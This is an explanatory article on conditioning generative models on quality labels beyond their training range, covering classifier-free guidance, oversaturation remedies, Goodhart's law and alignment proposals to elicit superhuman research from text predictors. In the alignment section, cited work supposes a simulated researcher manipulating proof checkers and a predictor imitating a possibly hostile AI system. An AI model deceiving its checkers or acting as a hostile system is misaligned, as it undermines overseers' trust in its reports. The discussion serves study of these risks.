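# Exaggerated surface markers when generative models are asked for more quality than they have seen

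## Asking a model for better work than any it was shown

A generative model is a computer program that produces new pictures, text or other data resembling the examples it was trained on. In conditional generation, or conditioning, the user supplies an extra input that describes the desired output. This input may be a caption, a topic or a statement of quality, such as the score raters gave a photograph for its beauty or an answer for its helpfulness. A user who wants good work requests a high score, and can request one higher than any training example received. The output might then be better than everything in the data, or it might only have more of what the highly rated examples happened to share, such as strong colour in pictures or length in answers, with no gain in what the raters cared about.

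### How a model learns to use a quality label

Each training example x, a picture or a piece of text, has a quality label y. Developers train the model to approximate p(x | y), the probability of each possible x among items with the label y. Poorly rated examples can stay in the data because the model has to learn what items rated 3 look like as well as items rated 8. After training, the user picks a target label and the model generates an x to match.

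Many current image models are diffusion models. Their developers add varying amounts of random noise to training pictures, sometimes enough to obliterate the picture, and train a network to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its label. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and removes part of the estimated noise until a clean image remains. The network uses the label at every step. A language model builds text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the program draws one, appends it and repeats the process. A quality label for text is usually a tag or phrase at the start of the document, and every later token depends on it.

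Suppose that picture scores in the training data run from 2 to 8. This span is the observed range. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y),

and if no picture ever received an 11, both the numerator and p(y = 11) are zero as far as the data go. The data simply do not define what an 11 looks like. The network returns a picture all the same, since a label is just a number that enters its arithmetic, and the picture depends on how the network came to use the numbers from 2 to 8.

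### Three requests that sound alike

People describe at least three different operations as asking a model for higher quality. The scores in these examples are invented.

| Request | Picture example | Text example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target at the top of the observed range | Ask for an 8, the highest score in the data | Ask for helpfulness 4, the highest rating in the data |
| Out-of-range target | Ask for an 11 | Ask for helpfulness 6 |
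| Amplification | Ask for an 8 and multiply the label's effect by seven | Ask for helpfulness 4 and triple the label's effect on the choice of each token |

Amplification strengthens the target value's influence without changing the value itself. The usual method, guidance, runs the model once with the label and once without it, then multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a number w, called the guidance scale. Setting w = 1 gives no amplification.

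These operations can fail for different reasons. A target of 8 is within the range of the training examples, though few of them may have that label. A target of 11 works only if the network still uses the label sensibly outside that range. Amplification uses a familiar label but can produce outputs that are unlikely under p(x | y). A bad picture at w = 7 is therefore weak evidence about what a target of 11 would produce, and a good picture at a target of 8 is not much stronger evidence. Most of the relevant experiments used amplification or targets inside the observed range.

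### What a high rating records

The labels come from a scorer, which may be a panel of people, the voters on a website or a second model trained to imitate human ratings. The scorer is meant to measure substance, such as whether an answer is correct or a picture is well made and fits its caption. But high ratings also correlate with surface markers, which are features that are easy to add without improving the work, usually saturated colour, fine detail, length and ornament. The model learns from the rating alone, and a score of 8 doesn't show how much of it came from a picture's composition and how much from its colourful sunset.

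Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure correlated with a goal stops tracking that goal when someone optimizes the measure hard. The correlation can break in several ways, which writers on the law have classified. For a quality label, optimizing hard means requesting a value at or past the edge of the data, or amplifying a value.

### The proposal to get research out of a text predictor

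Users of image generators face this question in practice. Its theoretical version comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 and 2023, several alignment researchers proposed treating a language model purely as a predictor of text. The user describes circumstances in which somebody would have written the desired document, and the model continues from that description, which in effect serves as the quality label.

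Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, considered a prompt in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions. Because that prompt fits an overconfident Alice as well as a brilliant one, Jermyn proposed adding evidence of her ability, such as 132 theorems with her proofs. But if the evidence consists of problems that humans have already solved, Alice cannot come out much more capable than the best humans. He therefore suggested a prompt reporting that Alice had solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers had confirmed her solutions. Such a prompt states an out-of-range target in words, and its writer doesn't need to know the solutions. Jermyn also noted that the confirmations might be worthless, since Alice could have manipulated the checkers in the imagined world, and he advised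 asking her for some of the proofs and checking them directly.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jozdien, 2022), which also considers simulating a superhuman researcher, explains the reason for doubt most clearly. Jozdien wrote that a condition sorts outcomes by likelihood, not by optimality. A prompt about somebody who wants a lot of paperclips produces a story about a trip to the shop, because that is how such stories usually go. By the same reasoning, a prompt that announces a work of genius produces the text most likely to follow such an announcement, which may not be a work of genius.

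*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment. It concludes that careful conditioning is the safest known way of drawing "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from large language models. This claim about relative safety rests on argument, as they ran no experiment in which a model's work surpassed its human sources. They also heavily qualified "slightly superhuman". It applies to single tasks, and the model must already have the capability, since conditioning only draws it out. They set the ceiling at "max human", meaning whatever some group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for which they suggested five years. This is still a human standard, though well above that of a typical author.

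If a model predicts only text that could exist today, no prompt will elicit work that no present-day author could plausibly produce, even when the model has the ability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore discussed asking models to predict future documents. Developers could mark every training document with its date and web address, and users could then request a document from a reliable source with a future date, which would be outside the range seen in training. Their informal trials with the models of the time were discouraging. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, tended to write from the standpoint of the present whatever date they gave it. When they asked a related model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022, but not consistently. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

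In one demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced an essay explaining that no single solution exists. They then presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center. This time the model produced text that claimed to present a full solution, outlined a "comprehensive approach" and promised to discuss the implications. They counted this as at least seemingly a real attempt, but noted that they had elicited a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the model's best try. The sample they printed has the style of a research report but contains no solution.

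One explanation for this difficulty is that a user can condition a model only on observations, never directly on facts. A prompt can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there. Quality labels have the same limit. A label records that a scorer gave a picture an 8, and the model has no separate input for whether the picture deserved it.

### Whether asking for too much does harm

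For out-of-range requests, Hubinger and colleagues advised asking for less. A user could list progressively less likely conditions, measure how the output improves down the list, and stop where it no longer improves. They did not expect a request past that point to make the output worse, and thought it would often still elicit the model's best work. They worried that the more advanced the requested work, the more likely a good predictor would be to attribute it to an AI system, possibly a hostile one, instead of a human, and write as that system would.

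Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, expected the work itself to get worse. Her example is a prompt that gives a character named Jane an IQ of 9000 and an unlimited computer. Describing a character as smart and honest helps only to the extent that characters described that way in the training text tend to answer correctly. Truthful text doesn't report an IQ of 9000, so the description suggests fiction, and in bad fiction the genius invents gadgets, talks in jargon and makes stupid mistakes when the plot needs them. Jane should therefore be more likely than a modestly described character to be an inventor and less likely to recite a correct blueprint. Adding that the story is definitely true does not help, because that sentence is part of the same implausible text. Nardo did not test this argument. It also depends on the meaning of words, so it would not explain a failure when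 the prompt uses a bare number such as 11, which carries no hint of genre.

Others deny that the best human work sets a limit at all. The forum page *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* includes a claim by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, that the upper bound on what a model can learn from its training examples is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the most capable example. This is hard to test, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower version on chess.

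In their theory, several experts each supply an equal share of the data. A model that imitates the data perfectly plays the average of the experts' strategies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. The model can beat the best expert when the program nearly always takes the most probable move instead of drawing moves in proportion to the model's probabilities. This setting, known as low temperature, amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which removes their blunders if each expert blunders in a different place.

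Zhang and colleagues trained models on human chess games from Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating, and measured each model's strength in 300 games against the program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues linked to less diverse data.

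So a chess model can outplay everyone it learned from, and because the improvement shows in game results, it is unlikely to be only stylistic. But the models received no ratings in training, and nobody asked them to play at a rating of 1500. They improved by cancelling errors, not by extending a trend past its end. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since named three ways a model can exceed its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess result is an example of denoising. Following an out-of-range label seems to require something closer to generalization, which the chess experiment provides no evidence about.

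### Caricature and how to recognise it

A cartoonist who draws a caricature finds what sets a face apart from the average face and enlarges it. As a formula,

x′ = average + k(x − average), with k greater than 1,

where x is some measured feature of an item and k is the degree of exaggeration. If training pictures have an average saturation of 40 and those rated 8 have 55, then k = 2 gives 40 + 2 × 15 = 70.

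Guidance has the same form, with w in place of k and the prediction without the label in place of the average. Requesting a score outside the training range can also produce the same result. Suppose the average score is 5 and the network has learned that saturation rises linearly, by five units for each point of score. A request for 8 is three points above the average and a request for 11 is six, so requesting 11 doubles the difference in saturation and again gives 70. Experiments would have to show whether real networks extend a straight line beyond their data.

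The formula treats every feature alike, but it suits some much better than others. Suppose hands are drawn correctly in 80 of 100 average pictures and in 95 of 100 pictures rated 8. Doubling that difference would require 110 correct pictures in 100, which is impossible. Saturation, length and detail can keep increasing long after correctness has reached its maximum, and exaggerating whatever distinguishes good hands from average ones may well not produce a better hand.

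To tell caricature from improvement, an experimenter should compare the extreme request with a request for the top observed label at ordinary strength. Surface markers are easy to measure, but measuring substance requires a held-out test of quality, one that did not supply the labels, such as new raters or a check of answers against known solutions. The scorer's own ratings cannot distinguish the two cases, because they may rise in both. If the markers rise while the held-out measures stall or fall, the output is caricature. If both rise, the improvement is real, and the extra length or colour may have been part of it, since a fuller proof is often longer. If a model returns much the same picture for an 11 as for an 8, the higher request had no effect, and the result is neither caricature nor improvement.

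## Oversaturated images at high guidance

Turning an image generator's guidance scale up far enough produces garish colours, hard contrast and simplified compositions. Most of the experiments condition the model on a caption or the name of an object, with no quality label, so they test only the effect of amplifying a condition, even though the images look like the result of asking for too much quality.

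### From two predictions to one

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described the standard method, classifier-free guidance, in 2022. An older method needed a second network to recognise the condition in a noisy picture, but theirs does not. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains that developers delete the condition from randomly chosen examples during training, so one network learns to estimate noise both with a condition, such as a caption, and without one.

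Write e(x|c) for the network's noise estimate on a noisy picture x with the condition c, and e(x) for its estimate without the condition. At every step of generation, the program computes

ê = e(x) + w[e(x|c) − e(x)]

and removes noise according to ê, which is the caricature formula applied to noise estimates. A common setting is w = 7.5, which starts from e(x|c) and adds the difference another six and a half times.

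Images generated at w = 1 are the natural baseline for measuring exaggeration, but their quality is usually too poor for practical use. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that text-to-image models without guidance tend to produce incoherent pictures that don't match the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear.

### The density that guidance aims at

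A noise estimate also contains information about which pictures are likely. For a perfectly trained network,

e(x) = −σ ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the amount of noise, p is the density of noisy pictures at that noise level, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which a small change to x raises the log-probability fastest. The same relation connects e(x|c) with p(x|c). Substituting both into the guidance formula and dividing by −σ gives

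∇ log p(x) + w[∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)] = ∇ log { p(x) · (p(x|c)/p(x))^w }.

Each step therefore uses the direction that belongs to the density

q(x) ∝ p(x) · (p(x|c)/p(x))^w.

Up to a constant, log q equals log p(x) + w[log p(x|c) − log p(x)], which is again the caricature formula. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the caption given the picture, so q favours pictures whose caption is easy to guess. Suppose one picture is twice as common among fox photographs as in the whole collection, and another is four times as common. The second picture gains a factor of 2 over the first at w = 1, and a factor of 2^7.5, or about 181, at w = 7.5.

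Whether this produces extreme pictures depends on how the captioned data compare with the rest, as two small examples show. Reduce a picture to one measured feature x, and write N(m, v) for a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Let the whole collection follow N(0, 1) and the captioned pictures N(1, 1). The log of the ratio is then x − 1/2, so

log q(x) = −x²/2 + w(x − 1/2) + constant = −(x − w)²/2 + another constant.

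The generated pictures follow N(w, 1). At w = 7.5, the average generated picture lies 6.5 standard deviations above the average captioned one. Only about one captioned picture in 25 billion would reach that value.

Now let the whole collection vary more and follow N(0, 4), with the captioned pictures still at N(1, 1). Then

log q(x) = (w − 1)x²/8 − w(x − 1)²/2 + constant,

which is a bell curve with mean 4w/(1 + 3w) and variance 4/(1 + 3w).

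| w | Whole collection N(0, 1): mean and variance of q | Whole collection N(0, 4): mean and variance of q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 1.20 and 0.40 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 and 1 | 1.28 and 0.17 |
| 15 | 15 and 1 | 1.30 and 0.09 |

With the wider collection, the mean never exceeds 4/3, however large w becomes, and at w = 7.5 nearly all the generated values lie where captioned pictures are common. Guidance mainly reduces variety in this case. A collection usually varies more than the pictures in it that fit one caption, so this example is probably closer to most features of real pictures. But a feature whose average shifts with the caption while its spread stays the same will behave like the first example, and one picture can have features of both kinds.

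### Samplers do not reach that density

A generator applies the formula separately at each noise level, to noisy versions of the two densities, so neither calculation determines what it will produce. Sharpening the noisy densities gives a different result from sharpening the clean density and then adding noise. The successive steps therefore don't belong to one consistent denoising process, and they aren't guaranteed to end at q.

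Bradley and Nakkiran proved the mismatch in a case simple enough to solve exactly. They took N(0, 2) for the whole collection and N(0, 1) for the captioned part, so the target density is N(0, 2/(w + 1)). They then solved the equations for two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh random noise at each step, and DDIM, which is deterministic once it has its starting noise. DDPM gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2 − 2w))/(2w − 1), and DDIM gives 2^(1 − w). At w = 7.5 the target variance is about 0.24, but DDPM produces 0.14 and DDIM 0.011. For the N(0, 4) example above, the same calculation gives DDIM a mean of about 1.44 and a variance of about 0.0001, compared with targets of 1.28 and 0.17, so DDIM overshoots the mean somewhat and loses nearly all variety.

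In another example, Bradley and Nakkiran used two well-separated clusters, one for each condition. Near the chosen cluster the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is almost constant, so the target density is nearly identical to the captioned data at any w above 1. Both samplers still moved the average away from the chosen cluster's centre. At high noise the clusters overlap, so the ratio is no longer constant and the early steps push the sample away from the other cluster. These calculations use exact predictions, so the shift is not caused by a badly trained network.

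Theoretical work since then has kept this conclusion. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) starts from the premise that guidance generally doesn't sample the target density. It also cites later work in which guidance shifts the averages of clusters and shrinks their spread even when the model's predictions are exact.

### Splitting the update into two parts

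Guidance can push predicted pixel values outside the range an image can hold, usually −1 to 1. Early remedies limited these extreme values without changing the guidance that produced them. Imagen, Google's 2022 text-to-image model, used dynamic thresholding, which clips and rescales the predicted clean image at each step. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) object that thresholding tends to remove detail. Thresholding also doesn't transfer directly to latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed representation with no such fixed range.

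Sadat and colleagues looked for the cause in the guidance update itself. Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy picture gives an estimate of the finished picture. Write D_c for this estimate with the condition and D_u for the one without. Guidance then takes the form

D_c + (w − 1)(D_c − D_u).

They split the difference D_c − D_u into a part parallel to D_c, which is a multiple of the picture, and a part orthogonal to it. For example, an invented picture of two grey pixels, where 0 is mid-grey, might have D_c = (0.6, −0.2) and D_c − D_u = (0.1, 0.1). The parallel part is then (0.06, −0.02) and the orthogonal part is (0.04, 0.12). At w = 7.5, adding 6.5 times the parallel part to D_c gives (0.99, −0.33), which is the same picture with 65 per cent more contrast. Adding 6.5 times the orthogonal part instead gives (0.86, 0.58), which is a different picture. In a colour picture, multiplying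 every value also moves the red, green and blue values of a pixel further apart, which makes the colours more saturated.

In their illustrations, guidance with the parallel part alone barely improved on an unguided picture and made it more saturated, while the orthogonal part alone improved the picture without oversaturating it. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks or removes the parallel part. It also caps the length of the update (rescaling) and subtracts some of the previous updates (reverse momentum). The projection has to use estimates of the finished picture. When they used noise estimates instead, the results hardly differed from ordinary guidance.

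They compared the two methods on five models. Three generate images from the class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two generate them from captions. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as encoded by a recognition network, and lower is better. They use precision to measure the quality of individual pictures and recall to measure variety. Saturation is the mean of the saturation channel, which runs from 0 for grey to 1. Each cell gives ordinary guidance first and APG second.

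| Model and w | FID | Precision | Recall | Saturation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDM2-S, 4 | 10.42, 6.49 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.48, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL, 2 | 8.65, 4.94 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.57, 0.67 | 0.37, 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 19.14, 9.34 | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.35, 0.56 | 0.37, 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 27.53, 22.21 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.36, 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 26.29, 25.35 | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.28, 0.18 |

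APG lowered saturation on every model and changed precision by at most 0.03. A classifier recognised the requested class in 96 per cent of APG's pictures and 97 per cent of the others, so the pictures fitted their conditions about as well as before. Lower saturation isn't always better, since a grey picture would score 0. But Sadat and colleagues also compared 100 pictures from each method with 100 real photographs, and found APG's colours closer to the real ones.

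These figures are for the whole method, and the parallel part accounts for less of the change than they might suggest. When Sadat and colleagues restored the parallel part to full strength on EDM2-S and kept the other two changes, saturation rose from 0.33 to 0.37, compared with 0.46 for ordinary guidance. Rescaling and reverse momentum therefore achieved 0.09 of the 0.13 reduction without any projection. Sadat and colleagues call projection the component mainly responsible, because removing either of the others raised saturation by at most 0.01. The components' effects probably overlap, so the share attributed to each depends on the order in which they are removed. Rescaling also shortens the largest updates as a whole, so some of the improvement may come simply from weaker guidance at those steps.

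Two works from 2026 support the geometric account. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) used autoguidance, which extrapolates from a weak model's prediction towards a strong model's, so it contrasts two models rather than a caption with no caption. Pictures became oversaturated once w passed about 2. The parallel part made up 50 to 60 per cent of the update's length, and removing it allowed w to rise to between 2.5 and 3 before oversaturation returned. Oversaturation can therefore occur even when the contrast doesn't involve a caption. Since it still returned by w = 3 without the parallel part, that part can't be the only cause.

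Han, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*, measured how much the guidance update overlaps the main direction of denoising. With an empty prompt as the contrast, the overlap was large in the early steps. When they instead used the same prompt with the tokens for its specific content removed, the update became almost orthogonal to the denoising direction. They say this agrees with Sadat and colleagues. They did not measure colour, so the results support an account of saturation only indirectly.

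### Colour that accumulates over broad areas

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, thought that the parallel and orthogonal split had reduced oversaturation without identifying its cause. They separated each prediction into high frequencies, which contain fine texture, and low frequencies, which contain broad shapes and smooth areas of colour. When they set the high frequencies to zero, the generated pictures lost some detail but stayed oversaturated, which suggests that the low frequencies are the cause.

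They then compared low-frequency predictions between consecutive steps. Zeroing the places where the predictions changed little relieved the oversaturation and left a plausible picture. Zeroing the places where the predictions changed a lot did not relieve it, and sometimes ruined the picture. Their explanation is that if guidance pushes a patch of sky in the same direction at every step, the pushes add up, and a larger w multiplies the sum until the colour reaches the end of its range. Pushes that vary in direction largely cancel.

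Their remedy halves the low-frequency guidance in the slow-changing places. The factor of one half rests on the claim that about two thirds of the picture falls below the chosen threshold, which is one standard deviation above the mean rate of change. About 84 per cent would fall below it under the bell-shaped distribution they assume. The derivation of the factor is therefore wrong, though the remedy may still work.

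On Stable Diffusion 2.1, raising the guidance scale w from 5 to 15 increased saturation from 0.32 to 0.39 under ordinary guidance and from 0.30 to 0.32 under the corrected method. At w = 15, the corrected method had an FID of 33.76, compared with 37.45 for APG and 39.85 for ordinary guidance (lower is better). At w = 5, ordinary guidance had the best FID of the three, so the correction helps only when guidance is strong enough to degrade the images substantially.

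The same experiments provide an independent test of APG, and they found a smaller effect than Sadat and colleagues had reported. On Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, Song and Lai found that APG reduced saturation from 0.39 to 0.36 (8 per cent), whereas Sadat and colleagues had reported a reduction from 0.28 to 0.18 (36 per cent) for the same model and scale. Even the figures for ordinary guidance disagree, so the two set-ups must differ in some way that matters. APG reduced saturation in both, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

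The two accounts are probably compatible. The parallel part is a scaled copy of the picture, and most of the variation in a photograph lies in its broad areas of light and colour. An update that keeps adding this copy therefore also pushes those areas the same way at every step.

### Steps that are too long, and errors that guidance exposes

A third possible cause is that the sampler takes finite steps. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) analyses the DDIM sampler with guidance. Let r be the noise level after a step divided by the level before it. Ordinary guidance moves the image along D_u − D_c with the coefficient (w − 1)(r − 1). Zhang showed that the correct coefficient for the features that separate the class from the rest is r^w − r in a simplified Gaussian model near the end of sampling.

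For very short steps, the two values agree. At w = 7.5 and r = 0.9, ordinary guidance gives −0.65 and the corrected step gives −0.45. At r = 0.5, a longer step, they give −3.25 and −0.49, so ordinary guidance overshoots more than sixfold. In a single jump to zero noise, ordinary guidance lands on the fully extrapolated picture D_u + w(D_c − D_u), while the corrected step lands on D_c.

Zhang replaced this one coefficient in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. In the hardest setting, with w = 9 and eight steps, FID improved from 27.86 to 20.88 over 50,000 pictures per method. At the 95th percentile, the share of pixels outside the permitted range fell from 0.57 to zero, and a classifier recognised the requested class nearly as often as before. However, KID, a related distance, worsened from 0.0108 to 0.0177. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a guidance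 setting of 12 and 256 pictures, the 95th percentile of pixel saturation fell from 0.134 to 0.009. The CLIP score, which uses a second model to measure how well picture and caption match, fell only slightly, from 0.320 to 0.314. Zhang describes the Stable Diffusion run as a smoke test, not a benchmark.

It is less clear whether the improvement comes from solving the guidance equations more accurately. If long steps were the whole problem, the gap between the methods should close as the number of steps grows. On CIFAR-10 at w = 9, the gap in out-of-range pixels widened between 8 and 32 steps, from 0.38 to 0.43 for one class and from 0.23 to 0.39 for another. Thirty-two steps may still be too few, since Zhang's theory requires about 74 equal steps at w = 7.5 to avoid overshooting. But when Zhang compared both methods with a 512-step run of ordinary guidance, the corrected pictures were no closer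 to it. The new coefficient may help partly by weakening the guidance.

Errors in the networks' predictions may also contribute. Luo and colleagues point out that some of these errors do no harm at w = 1, because they move probability around in loops that leave the overall density unchanged. Guidance samples from a different density, where the same errors no longer cancel. In a Gaussian setting with known answers, these errors accounted for most of the discrepancy between learned and exact predictions at large w. Filtering them out also seemed to preserve the structure of objects in CIFAR-10 pictures. Luo and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of degraded samples. It fits broken objects better than strong colour, which already has explanations that don't involve network error.

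### Is this Goodhart's law?

Class-conditional models oversaturate even though a class name such as "golden retriever" contains no rating. This counts against a Goodhart reading, in which the model has learned that colour accompanies high ratings and guidance amplifies the colour, because that reading requires ratings to have entered the condition. In the autoguidance experiment, the two contrasted predictions did not differ even in class name. If reducing the parallel part of the guidance update also lowers saturation while precision holds, then much of the saturation comes from the sampling procedure and not from anything the model associates with quality. The results of Sadat and colleagues fit this well.

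The unchanged precision score is weak evidence that APG removes nothing of value. The oversaturated pictures from EDM2-S had a precision of 0.85, exactly the same as APG's much more natural ones, so precision does not detect oversaturation. The projection also does not distinguish between sources of contrast. If the prompt were for a vivid, award-winning photograph, and the model had learned that such photographs are vivid, some of that learned vividness would also be in the parallel part, and APG would remove it along with the rest.

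A better reply to the sampling account is that the extra contrast belongs to the condition. In a half-denoised picture of someone in a coat, suppose a single colour value runs from −1 for blue to 1 for red. If half the captions that fit the blur mention a red coat and half a blue one, the estimate without a caption is 0, a grey. With the caption "a red coat" it might be 0.8. Guidance at w = 7.5 then gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6, far outside the range.

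The same holds for things other than coats. For perfect predictions, D_u is the average of D_c over all the captions that fit the noisy picture, and averaging pulls values towards the middle. On average over pictures and captions, the product of D_c with D_c − D_u therefore equals the mean squared length of D_c minus that of D_u, which cannot be negative. A caption that narrows the possibilities will, on average, increase the contrast of the estimate. Guidance then exaggerates this real difference by multiplying it.

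Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) formalize this reply in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They model the pictures for one condition as several clusters equally far from a common centre, and unconditional pictures as a single broad blob around that centre. They justify the blob by the poor quality of unconditional pictures, which suggests that the network has learned only a coarse version of the whole collection.

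Pfrommer and colleagues solved the guided process exactly for this model. Guidance moves a cluster at centre + d to centre + w·d, then concentrates the samples around the image that the sampler produces when its starting noise is zero. The model therefore shows both exaggeration and loss of variety, which the two bell-curve examples showed separately. Pfrommer and colleagues also report both effects in large pretrained image models. With a single cluster, their solution reduces to the earlier N(0, 1) example, and the deterministic sampler produces exactly N(w, 1).

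In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) raised the guidance scale on Mochi, a text-to-video model, using prompts that people had written to provoke failures. For unusual combinations such as a snowy beach, the failure rate fell from 47.2 to 29.7 per cent. The colours also became saturated, which they explain, following earlier work, by saying that a larger scale "amplifies every attribute at once". A correction aimed only at the unusual element repaired 70 per cent of failures, compared with 54 per cent for the larger scale, and kept the colours natural. The larger scale therefore improved the content of the videos, but the saturation that came with it was avoidable.

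A larger guidance scale brought no such gain when the prompt excluded something. For prompts such as a highway with no vehicles, it repaired 17 per cent of failures, while generating again with new noise repaired 25 per cent. Kang and Zwicker measured how much the model's prediction changed when they added the difficult part of a prompt. Among prompts with a negation, the prediction changed more for those that failed. They infer that the words "no vehicles" move the prediction towards vehicles. If so, a larger scale cannot correct the error, because guidance amplifies the model's response to a phrase whether or not that response matches the phrase's meaning.

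On this evidence, oversaturation is a caricature in the sense of the formula, but mostly not a case of Goodhart's law. Guidance exaggerates the difference between a definite prediction and an indefinite one, and that difference includes contrast regardless of the caption. The sampler adds to the exaggeration by overshooting the target density and perhaps by taking steps that are too long. A sharper test would use captions for scenes that look dull in real photographs, such as fog over a grey sea. A larger w should make these pictures greyer if guidance exaggerates only what the caption implies, but more contrasted and colourful, like other images, if the general gain in contrast dominates.

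IQA-Adapter, an image model given a target quality score, and MIRO, an image model given seven scores at once, can be guided away from a low label and toward a high one. The update then contains what the scorer rewarded as well as the image contrast that guidance tends to add anyway. An experimenter who sees saturated colours in these models' images has to subtract the saturation that a neutral caption produces at the same w before blaming the label. Guided language models apply the same formula to next-token probabilities, but text has no pixel contrast to inflate, so exaggeration in it needs another explanation.

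## IQA-Adapter, an image model given a target quality score

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image model that Stability AI released in 2023, gave many users their first chance to enter a quality label as a number.

### The aesthetic score in SDXL

In SDXL, a base model starts the picture and a second network, the refiner, finishes it, according to Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-refiner Model Card*. Invoke, a program that runs SDXL, includes a positive and a negative aesthetic score among the refiner's settings. Its guide *Using the Refiner* explains that SDXL's training pictures had aesthetic scores, and that a high positive score guides the output towards pictures that scored well. Draft documentation for another SDXL program, in a code review hosted by SemanticDiff, states that the positive score acts through the positive text condition. The negative score presumably acts through the other prediction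 in the guidance formula. If so, guidance multiplies the difference between the two scores, and a user who enters a high positive score both chooses a target value and amplifies it.

The documentation for ComfyUI, a program for assembling image-generation steps, recommends a score of 7.5 and calls this the standard setting in SDXL's training. That is doubtful, because a network trained with a score of 7.5 for every picture could not have learned what a higher or lower score means. The documentation also warns that an AI system wrote it.

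The refiner has little scope to improve a picture's substance. It specialises in the low-noise stage of generation, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, and typically runs for about the last fifth of the steps. The layout is mostly settled by then, so the score can change texture and colour more easily than composition.

### How the LAION predictor scores a picture

LAION, a non-profit that collects image data from the web, built a widely used aesthetic predictor that estimates the mark out of 10 people would give a picture for how much they like it. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) lists three sources of ratings for the second version: 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com.

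The predictor never works on the pixels directly. CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, first turns the picture into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, and so on. The predictor then computes

score = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …,

with weights a and a constant b fitted to the ratings. RiversHaveWings (2021), a developer of image-generating programs, had already fitted such a formula to the contest photographs and used the weights as a direction in which to push generated pictures to make them more "aesthetic". Schuhmann also tried networks that can represent curves. They predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the linear formula because he preferred the look of the pictures it ranked highest. The scoring code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has several layers with no curved function between them, and a stack of linear layers still computes a single linear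 formula.

A linear score has no built-in point at which more of a rewarded feature becomes too much. If one combination of CLIP's numbers tracks vivid colour and another tracks a well-placed subject, extra vividness can make up for poor placement at a fixed rate. Very strong colour could lower the score only through the way CLIP encodes it. The predictor also receives no caption, so it cannot penalise a picture for showing the wrong thing.

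High scores are rare. Of 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions, about 600 million scored 5 or more, 12 million scored 6 or more, and 625,000, or about one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more. If the SDXL refiner's labels came from a predictor like this one, a request for 7.5 would be within the 1-to-10 scale but near or past the edge of the data.

### From a score to two tokens

*IQA-Adapter* (Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues, 2024), published at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, made a score an input to the whole generation process. IQA stands for image quality assessment, the automatic rating of defects such as blur, noise and compression damage. The researchers used both IQA models and models that rate aesthetics, including LAION's, and trained a separate adapter for each scorer or combination.

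An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed, in this case SDXL's base model. Abud and colleagues standardised the quality scores by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a score of 0 is average and the 99th percentile is about 2.33 if the scores follow a bell curve. A small module turns the standardised score q into two tokens in the same format as the text prompt's tokens.

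SDXL uses its text tokens through attention, in which each part of the picture takes a weighted average of information from the tokens. The adapter adds a separate attention term for the two quality tokens:

output = attention(picture, text) + λ · attention(picture, quality).

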